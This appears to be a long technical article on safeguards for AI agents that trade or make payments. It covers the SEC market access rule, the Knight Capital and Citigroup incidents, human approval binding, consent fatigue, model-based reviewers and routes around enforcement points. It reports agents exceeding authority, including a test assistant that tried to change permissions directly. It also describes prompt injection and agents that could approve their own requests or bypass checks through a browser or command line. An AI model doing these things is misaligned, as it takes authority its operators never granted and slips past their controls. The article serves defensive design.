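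Retail customers already use agents for such trades. The Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a 19-year-old whose agent trades options in his account at Public, an online broker. He says one trade of two contracts returned more than 500%, but an option can also lose its entire value.

New borrowing rules from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, took effect in June 2026. They replace its day-trading requirements, including a $25,000 minimum for customers classed as frequent day traders (FINRA, 2026). According to CE Council's *Firm Element Focus*, customers with margin accounts, which allow borrowing, must now keep enough of their own money in the account to match their market exposure at any point in the day. Brokers have until October 20, 2027 to phase in the change.

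### What SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, or give customers access to one. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Brokers must also reject orders that exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates.

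A second group of controls covers compliance with other regulations. The broker must block trades in securities that a customer is not allowed to trade, let only approved people and accounts use its trading systems, and immediately report completed trades to surveillance staff.

The rule sets no numerical thresholds. The broker chooses "appropriate" ones, and its controls must be "reasonably designed" to work. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing as the basis for this certification.

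All of these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with one exception. After a thorough review, the broker may use a written contract to hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to information about the person behind the trades. The first broker remains responsible for those controls and may not hand over the credit, capital, price, size and duplicate checks. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff added in 2014 that the customer must not be trading for its own account. The Review also reports that brokers may use independent risk-management tools.

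A size limit in an AI agent's own code therefore cannot replace the broker's. A customer can add stricter limits, but if the customer could raise the broker's thresholds, the broker would no longer have exclusive control of them.

### Knight Capital's disconnected position limit

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of a fault in its order-routing software. Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports these findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

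The router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until it had filled the whole amount. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was full. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on August 1 the eighth server began running the old function.

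While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, producing over 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, far too small for an ordinary size limit to stop. When the orders ended, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its net position was about $350 million, but its gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

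Several controls existed but could not stop the orders:

- A price check blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best market price, but did not cover orders that Knight received before the market opened, as it had these 212.
- Limits for some trading groups left out open orders, and no firm-wide capital threshold could block new ones.
- The main monitoring program showed positions only after trades had happened. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when volume was high.

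Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened, but had to work out the cause. Knight had no control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it, which would have shown that customers' orders were already filled. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

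The market access rule was already in force, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March. The certification said that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup's hard blocks and warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, this created a basket worth $444 billion.

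The trader didn't notice the mistake because the price feed was unavailable. The field the trader checked should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price of $7,684.40. The software multiplied by −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

The trader could override the order system's soft blocks but not its hard blocks, which cancelled an order. The system listed 711 warnings in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines. The PRA counts 65 of them as hard blocks. Without scrolling through the list, the trader clicked a button that overrode all the soft blocks. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

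| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader overrode the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Not suspended before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

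The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, but the rest was still over 3,000 times the intended trade. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and lost $48 million. The trading algorithm helped limit the sales by dividing the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. The automatic suspensions also helped, but they came after trading had begun. By the time the trader cancelled, 283 of the 284 orders that reached the algorithm had partly traded.

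The main hard block on value allowed up to $2 billion for each stock, so it would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks worth up to $698 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the value of the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had only a warning at $100 million. During the incident, the software lacked the market data to calculate the basket's total value, so the warning didn't show it. The FCA found that a hard block on the whole basket would have prevented the incident.

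A hard block at 95% of average daily volume would have done the same, but Citigroup applied it to orders sent directly to the market and not to orders sent through this algorithm. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, lowered the limit per stock to $250 million, added the volume block and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit is still about 70 times the intended trade, so it alone would not stop a basket ten times the intended size. The FCA fined the broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

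Overridable warnings are weak safeguards for people because people get used to prompts. The problem is different for an AI agent. If its trading tool accepts an argument such as `override_warnings=true`, the model decides whether the warning matters, so the safeguard depends on the model's judgment even though ordinary code produced the warning.

### Switches that cancel everything

A cancel-all switch blocks new orders before cancelling the open ones, because an agent could otherwise replace each cancelled order. The software must also confirm each cancellation with the exchange, since some orders may trade before the request arrives.

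The switch does not undo trades or sell what the account already holds. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still had billions of dollars in unwanted positions. Cancelling orders can also leave half of a paired trade in place, as the rejected sale did in 2018, so someone has to check the remaining exposure.

Rule 15c3-5 does not specifically mention such a switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. At Citigroup, the trader noticed an unexpected exposure at 9:07 a.m. and canceled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

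An automatic trigger can act sooner. Knight already had one that shut down trading for certain strategies in one trading group when losses passed a limit, but it did not cover the router. For an AI agent, the switch should be on the broker's servers, where it can reject the agent's credential, and the agent must not have permission to turn trading back on.

### Limits on retail trading agents

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* shows how quickly brokers introduced trading agents in 2026. Public began rolling out its agent on March 31, followed by Robinhood on May 27, Coinbase on June 11 and SoFi in late June. Finder's *What happens to your money* compares their controls.

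| Service | Controls |
|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | A separate account that the customer funds, a notification for each trade, and a way to disconnect the agent |
| Public Agents | The customer approves each agent before it starts, and all actions stay inside the broker's system |
| SoFi Composer | The customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | A separate sub-account with limits on capital, trade size and permitted assets, all set by the user |

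Coinbase's limits are closest to the pre-trade checks described above, though their protection depends on the amounts the user chooses. Robinhood's separate account limits losses to the money in it, as long as the agent can only buy shares with cash. Borrowing money or selling options would remove that guarantee, and Robinhood added options trading by agents soon after the launch. Its notifications report trades only after they happen. Customers should also check whether disconnecting an agent cancels its open orders. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* quotes Robinhood's warning that agents' trading strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

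Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit connected agents, and that customers bear the risk of their trades. The market access rule does little to change this, because its financial checks are meant to limit the broker's exposure. An agent that puts a customer's entire cash balance into one failing company may not expose the broker to any loss.

Public evidence of agents' mistakes is still mostly anecdotal. On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but accidentally sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder notes that the bot was not connected to a brokerage account. A maximum value per transfer, enforced outside the bot, would have blocked the payment.

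The use of trading agents may grow faster than the evidence about them. The US head of Moomoo, another broker, told the newspaper that agents could account for about 20% of the company's trading volume by the end of 2026, though this is Moomoo's own forecast for a service it offers.

### What regulators have told brokers

FINRA included AI agents among the risks in its oversight report for 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), brokers should consider monitoring which systems an agent can access, defining when people oversee it, logging its actions, and restricting what it can do. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, lists trade execution agents as one of six types that firms are beginning to explore, and warns that agents may exceed a user's intended authority. The post creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules and the securities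 laws still apply whatever technology a firm uses.

Britain's FCA similarly says that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must understand how much autonomy the system has and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

Seven Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman about AI agents on June 23, 2026, and asked for a reply by July 31. According to Finder, their 13 questions include when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether current rules can apply to agents at all.

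The letter also raises the risk that many agents trained on similar data will make the same trades. Limits on individual accounts do not address this. If 10,000 agents each buy $5,000 of the same small company's shares one morning, their orders total $50 million, even though every order is within its account's limit.

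## Human sign-off

The invoice policy requires a person to approve payments of more than $500, up to $5,000. Code can deterministically hold such a payment until an approval arrives, but the approver's decision is not deterministic. The value of that decision depends on what the approver sees, how many other requests they face, and whether the payment that goes out is the one they approved.

### One payment, from request to approval

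Suppose the agent proposes paying Hale Paper $1,840 for order HP-1203. A sound sign-off takes five steps:

1. The gateway freezes the request. It stores every field that affects the outcome (supplier, account number, amount, currency and order number) in a record that the agent cannot edit, and calculates a hash of that record.
2. The approval screen reads the fields from the frozen record. Next to them it shows the purchase order and the bank account on file, which come from the company's own systems.
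3. The approver confirms by a means that the agent cannot operate.
4. The software stores the approval with the hash, the approver's identity, the time and an expiry time, such as one hour later.
5. Just before paying, the payment service checks that the request still matches the hash and that the approval has neither expired nor been used. It then marks the approval as used and pays.

The third step is easy to get wrong because an agent that works in the approver's own browser can click any button there. Biometric Update points out that an approval record is meaningless if the agent can approve its own request. For riskier requests, the article proposes a tap on a passkey (a cryptographic key stored on a phone or security device) or a biometric check that detects a live person.

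The same article gives the example of an employee who requests access to a dashboard. In the last step, the service that grants access takes the account, dashboard and access level from the stored record and ignores the agent's output. It also checks that the employee still qualifies and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the employee has moved to other work since asking, the request goes back for review.

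Approving one action is much narrower than approving just-in-time elevation, where a single "yes" covers everything the role can do until it expires.

### Approving the action or the agent's summary

Many agents write their own approval requests. The invoice agent might write, "Pay Hale Paper's October invoice for $1,840, which matches the order." The approver agrees to that sentence, but the software carries out a tool call, and nothing forces the two to match. If the model has misread the account number, its summary will repeat the error or leave the number out. A fraudulent email that has steered the agent can also shape the summary.

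Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the model checking Claude Code's actions receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because the agent could use it to talk the model into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. A human approver could be persuaded in the same way. The agent's explanation can still help the approver, provided the screen labels it as the agent's and keeps it separate from the fields that describe the action.

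Exact fields are only useful if the approver can understand them. A payment has five fields, but a command that an agent runs on a server may be hundreds of characters long. Such a command has to be translated for the approver, and the translation can be wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, using the tools' published descriptions. In a simulation where the user had banned one of these categories, the ban missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it. For payments, ordinary code can translate the account number by looking it up in the supplier file and displaying the name listed there.

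### Changes after approval

Minutes or hours can pass between an approval and the payment. Several changes in that time can make the approved payment wrong, and the software may still send it if it doesn't check again.

| What changes | Result without a second check |
|---|---|
| The amount | The approver agreed to $1,840 and the agent sends $4,840, which is still below the $5,000 refusal |
| The account number | The right amount goes to a stranger |
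| The state of the order | A colleague has paid by cheque in the meantime, so Hale Paper receives the money twice |
| The approver's authority | Someone who lost the right to approve payments this morning still releases one this afternoon |
| The approval itself | The agent uses one approval for two payments |

European payment law has addressed changes to a payment's amount or payee since 2019. Banks there must often check two different kinds of proof, such as a password and the customer's phone, which is called strong customer authentication. For online payments, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical rules, adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the amount and payee that the payer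 agreed to.

A bank can have the customer's phone generate such a code by running the amount, the payee and a secret key stored on the phone through a cryptographic function. The phone shows "€1,840 to Hale Paper", the customer confirms, and the phone sends the code. If an agent or malware changes the amount to €4,840, the bank calculates a different code and rejects the payment.

Applying the rule raises questions that also matter for agents. In the European Banking Authority's (EBA's) *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a questioner asks whether the code may cover only part of the payee's identifier. If it covered only the last four digits of an account number, a fraudster whose account ended in the same digits could receive the money. Another question, in the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, is whether the payer must be made aware of every payee in a batch. If approvers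 see only the total, they cannot notice one false supplier among forty.

Dynamic linking does not cover the order's status, so it would not prevent the duplicate payment to Hale Paper. It also does not help a payer who agrees to the wrong account. The directive behind the rule is due for replacement. The European Parliament (2026) sent the negotiated text of a new payment services regulation to its economic committee in May, so payment companies will have to check their systems against the new wording.

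### Execution grants

Wu and colleagues extend the binding to other high-risk actions and to every field that matters. They define an execution grant as authority to carry out one exact action once. In their example, a company's finance department asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient, Alice. The agent turns this request into a proposal to send Alice 7,500 USDC on a named network, with a maximum fee of 25. The proposal may not leave any field to be filled in later.

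The software then checks two policies. A root policy allows up to 10,000, and an operational policy, which can tighten the root policy but never loosen it, allows up to 9,000. The software also requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved. If any of this evidence is missing, expired or contradictory, the software refuses. Otherwise it issues a grant.

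A grant starts as "issued" and can move to only one of three final states, "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". When the agent tries to use the grant, the payment software compares the action with the approved one:

id(*action now*) = id(*action approved*)

Here id is a hash of all the fields written in a standard form. Changing the recipient from Alice to Bob changes the hash, so the software rejects the transfer. It also rejects the transfer if either policy has a new version, the recorded circumstances have changed, or any of the evidence is no longer valid.

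The software must make these checks, mark the grant as used and send the money as one indivisible step. A unique number on each grant is not enough, because two servers could both accept the number before either had a record of the other's use. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. Their test program kept the grants in memory and made no real transfers, so the result supports the logic but doesn't show that a production payment system would behave the same way.

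Strict binding can void an approval over a change that doesn't matter. In the example, the recorded circumstances include the version number of the account's ledger, so any other transaction that changes the ledger would void the approval. On a busy account, the approvers would have to review the same request repeatedly. A company could instead record only that the balance covers the payment, which is the fact that matters here.

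Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid grant does not prove that the evidence was true or that the original instruction captured what the person wanted. If Alice's entry on the approved list contains a fraudster's account, the software will still pay the fraudster, though only once.

### When a second approver helps

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared commercial and military computer security. According to *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text, they argued that most companies need their records to be correct more than secret. An important safeguard is separation of duties, which prevents any one person from carrying out a sensitive sequence of steps alone. In a purchase, one employee authorizes the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes the payment. An employee who invents a supplier then needs colleagues' help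 to get money out.

The rule applies to each transaction. A clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, but may not do both for the same payment. Software can enforce this by comparing the preparer's name with the approver's.

When an agent makes the request, the comparison has to include the person who instructed it. If the clerk tells the agent to pay Hale Paper and then approves the payment, the log lists an agent and an approver, but only one person has taken part. The payment service can prevent this by comparing the approver with the `sub` field of the agent's token, which names the clerk. The rule also fails if the agent can use the approver's login.

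Separation of duties protects well against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. Its value against honest mistakes depends on whether the second person makes the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose a company's agents send 200 requests a day for approval, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones. The number that gets through each day is

200 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06,

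or one about every 17 days. A second reviewer of equal skill who works independently catches 70% of what the first one missed. That leaves 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 a day. But suppose the second reviewer trusts the first, checks only one request in ten and accepts the rest. This reviewer catches just 7% of what the first one missed.

| Review | Harmful requests approved per day | One about every |
|---|---|---|
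| None | 0.2 | 5 days |
| One reviewer | 0.06 | 17 days |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.018 | 56 days |
| A second reviewer who mostly trusts the first | 0.056 | 18 days |

The last arrangement nearly doubles the number of signatures and adds one day. To keep the reviews independent, the software can hide the first decision from the second reviewer. Giving each reviewer different evidence also helps. One could compare the invoice with the order while the other confirms the bank details with the supplier.

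The hard limit of $5,000 still matters because it caps the loss from each harmful payment. With one reviewer, about 22 harmful payments a year get through, which could cost the company up to $110,000. With two independent reviewers, it could lose up to about $33,000. The company can compare the difference with the cost of the second reviewer's time, which is more than three hours a day at one minute per request.

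### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. Although three people had reviewed the transaction, the bank also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the entire loan three years early.

In his 2021 decision, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described how it happened. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily handle Revlon's refinancing, so staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal, the amount originally borrowed, to an internal account so that it never left the bank. That took entries in three fields. One contractor filled in only one, a second contractor checked the work, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that the one field was enough.

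Flexcube warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The staff expected the interest payments to leave the bank, so the warning matched their expectations. A screen showing the total about to go out would have given each of them a chance to notice that it was more than a hundred times too large.

Citibank's procedure separated the duties correctly, but it gave no protection against this error. The three people shared a false belief about the software and looked at the same settings, so their errors were not independent. A hard limit that compared outgoing money with the interest due would not have depended on anyone's belief about those settings.

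The bank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million, according to the legal research service Midpage (2022). Judge Furman ruled that the remaining lenders could keep roughly $500 million because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the dispute began.

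### How carefully people check

The actual catch rate may be below 70%. In its August post, NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of consent fatigue, in which people approve requests out of habit to keep the work moving. It compares this with a known attack on logins, in which criminals who have a stolen password send the victim repeated phone prompts until the victim taps "approve". Habitual approval also undermines accountability, because the log shows that a person approved a request they didn't really consider.

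Claude Code users were accepting 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in the company's earlier article on auto mode. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of the active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

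Anthropic also measured how often people reject dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

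At a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer in the earlier example would let a harmful request through about every six days, compared with every five days with no review. But the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an accountant approving a payment. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these prompts with its own automated check.

People did better in Yan's experiment, which used everyday tasks and plain language. In it, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 scripted actions on a day of emails and travel. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

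The participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since 88% of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while 35% let it read recent bank transactions. The session used no real money and took about 11 minutes, so it shows how people decide when the prompts are few and new, but not how they decide after a month.

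### How often to ask

Officials disagree about how much of this work people can do. At a conference on October 21, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for a technology program at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited money for contractors. He would give agents narrow privileges, monitor them constantly, and have them do the work and report back.

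The numbers support part of each position. Staff who face hundreds of prompts a day may catch so few harmful requests that the prompts add little protection. But a report after the fact cannot stop a payment, so Rojas's approach suits reversible actions. The two positions also differ less than they seem to, because a person can be in the loop without approving every step.

One way to ask less often is to have people approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible remedy for consent fatigue. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people read plans more closely. But a user may reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to write the program, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers people notice.

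Like a summary, a plan in ordinary prose can leave out details. "Pay this week's invoices", for example, does not specify the suppliers or amounts. Approving a plan limits the agent only if code checks each later action against it, as code could if the plan were a list of 40 suppliers, accounts and amounts.

Another method is to ask a person for approval only when an agent needs more authority than it already has. Progent did this for 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo.

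Users can also set rules in advance. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which deferred those decisions until the prompts appeared. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action.

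Part of that difference could come from who received the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private data were not asked about it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. Yan also filled the standing-rules group with later recruits instead of assigning everyone at random. Even so, a person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, so loose "allow" rules were not the main problem.

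Asking people to approve fewer requests can be safer, depending on which requests still reach them. Suppose ordinary rules settle 188 of the 200 daily requests and send the other 12 to a reviewer, who has time to study them and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If every harmful request is among those 12, one gets through about every 50 days, which is almost as good as having two independent reviewers check everything. But if the rules wrongly approve a quarter of the harmful requests, one gets through about every 15 days, which is slightly worse than having a single reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful requests among all 200. A company should therefore test its rules on known bad requests before letting them settle requests without human review.

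### A model in the approver's place

Anthropic addresses consent fatigue with auto mode, in which a language model reviews Claude Code's actions and the software blocks those the model classifies as dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the commands from the study with 1,053 testers, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

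The reviewer does less well on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone further than its users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

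An independent company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None succeeded against three recent Claude models. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so this test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

In coding work, the reviewing model probably catches more than a user who clicks "yes" by habit. But when a person must sign off, code can guarantee that no payment above $500 leaves unless someone the agent cannot impersonate has confirmed those exact fields. That guarantee holds even if the person decides badly. If a model gives the approval instead, the hold becomes a model-based safeguard, because the payment then depends on the model's judgement of text that the agent helped to produce. An attacker who finds wording that deceives the model may be able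 to use the same wording against every company that relies on it.

A reviewing model does not have this effect if it can only refuse actions or send them to a person. Another group in Yan's study had such an arrangement. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, and the participants approved 46% of the unrequested ones.

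Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Claude Code also still applies users' explicit deny rules before the model evaluates an action. The invoice company can likewise use a model to flag suspicious invoices, as long as the model's output never releases a payment that is awaiting human approval.

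## Actions that reach a system without passing the check

The hold for sign-off applies only to payments that go through the gateway. If the agent can also open the payment service's website in a browser, a $1,840 payment made there never reaches an approver. Complete mediation rules out such a route, but a design document can't prove that none exists, so the operator has to list the routes and try each one.

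### Five routes to one payment

Suppose the company puts its $500 limit in the payment tool, the wrapper around `pay_invoice` in the agent's code. The table lists five ways the agent could send money out of the account, and compares putting the limit there with putting it in the payment service.

| Route | Limit in the payment tool | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool | Applies | Applies |
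| The payment service's website, in a browser | Does not apply | Applies |
| A general command line | Does not apply | Applies |
| Another agent with its own payment tool | Applies only if that tool has the same limit | Applies |
| A direct call to the payment service's API | Does not apply | Applies |

All five routes end at the payment service, so a limit there covers them all, including those that a limit in one tool would miss. The right-hand column is correct only if the service recognises the agent on every route and no payment can bypass it. An agent using a browser still logged in as the clerk would get her $10,000 limit, and an agent that can log in to the company's bank directly could make a payment without sending the service a request.

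*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts this exercise from the effect. The operator finds the system that makes the effect permanent, here the payment service's ledger, and works backwards to everything that can send that system a request. A list of the agent's tools is a poor starting point because it leaves out routes that nobody meant to provide.

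*guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes by which the software around a model can carry out an action, and analyses which controls check each one. A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. One gateway design covers calls sent over HTTP, the web's protocol, but not calls to a tool server that runs on the agent's machine and exchanges messages with it locally. Five of the 15 routes bypass every control design except those in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The test workload used only four of the routes, so part of the comparison is based only on analysis of the designs.

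Developers can also miscount the routes in their own systems. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system whose kernel contains a gateway for tool calls. Its developer first claimed that all 123 routes from agent to system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a new count showed 59 routes, 43 of which passed through one. *Metis* (2026) argues that any such check should be accompanied by a list of the routes it covers, because tools with different checks can have equivalent effects.

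A test assistant built to file requests tried to change permissions directly. In response, Biometric Update proposes a design in which the agent's connection can only read permissions and a separate service can change them. The application then refuses the agent's attempt whether a deadline, a misleading document or the model's own reasoning led to it. To test this, the operator recreates the situation with a verified user and an urgent deadline, and lets the agent try to grant access. The application should refuse, and the user's permissions should be unchanged. The operator needs to check the permissions directly, because the agent's report of a refusal doesn't prove that nothing changed.

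### Typed tools, browsers and terminals

The $500 rule is easy to apply to `pay_invoice(supplier="Hale Paper", amount=900)` because the amount has its own field. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe calls like this as typed. Each names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can authenticate the caller, validate the fields and record the request.

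In a browser, the same payment might reach the check as a click at a certain point on the screen. The click's effect depends on the page, the amount the agent typed several steps earlier, and whether a notification has just moved the button. On a command line, the agent could make the payment with one of several programs, or with a script that calculates the amount only when it runs.

A check on the typed tool needs one comparison, while a check on the browser has to read the completed form when the agent submits it. A check on the terminal would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, and no general procedure can do that.

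Browsers are still useful because they work with older systems that have no suitable API. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use typed calls where they are adequate, fall back on the screen where necessary, and apply the same policy to both. Otherwise, they warn, the fallback becomes "a path around controls". For example, an invoice agent that downloads bills from suppliers' websites needs a browser, but that browser doesn't need to be logged in to the payment service.

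### One policy for five interfaces

Zhu and Wang's study, from October 2026, proposes a way to apply one policy to several interfaces. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The operator lists every route to a payment, with its starting point, its enforcement point and the system that carries it out.
2. Software checks that every listed route crosses an enforcement point.
3. When the agent acts, software translates the action into a standard description with ten fields, including the operation, the recipient and the quantity. The policy reads only this description, so a $900 payment gets the same decision from the browser as from the API.
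4. If the policy allows the payment, the software issues a single-use ticket for it.
5. Just before paying, the software checks everything again. It reports success only if the payment service returns a matching receipt.

The check in step 2 treats the system as a graph, a set of points joined by connections. Let *C* be the set of enforcement points. For every path π from the start of a listed route to its permanent effect, the software requires

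π ∩ *C* ≠ ∅.

The software can test whether every path contains at least one enforcement point by deleting the enforcement points from the graph. If a path still connects the agent's browser to the ledger, the browser can bypass the check.

A ticket works only on the interface the software issued it for, because two interfaces may fill in missing details differently. For example, the website might assume dollars while the command line assumes euros. If the agent presents a website ticket on the command line, the software cancels the ticket and the agent has to request a new one.

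Changing routes could also cause a duplicate payment. Suppose the agent pays Hale Paper through the website, the receipt gets lost, and the agent tries again through the API. The software records the outcome of the website payment as unknown, not refused, and then blocks the API payment if both attempts carry the same identifier.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document, sending a message, recording a ledger entry and granting access. Each could be carried out through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server, which made 60 routes. They wrote 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two differently structured programs, for 3,464 runs. Every run ended as they had specified.

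They also calculated how many scenarios simpler controls would decide correctly:

| Controls in place | Scenarios decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 of 1,732 (33.3%) |
| A check that the target's recorded state hasn't changed, with no policy | 672 (38.8%) |
| One policy for all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full method | 1,732 (100%) |

A shared policy accounts for most of the improvement over a guard on one interface, but it still missed 292 scenarios. In 96, the agent switched routes after approval. In another 96, the target changed after approval. In the other 100, individually permitted steps combined to cause harm. The percentages depend on the researchers' chosen mix of scenarios, so they can't be used to estimate how many harmful actions each control would stop in a company.

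In another test, Zhu and Wang introduced 24 faults into the recorded routes and related settings, for example by removing a route or adding a connection around the enforcement point. The checking software rejected all 24. An operator can run a similar test by adding a known bypass to a test system and confirming that the review finds it.

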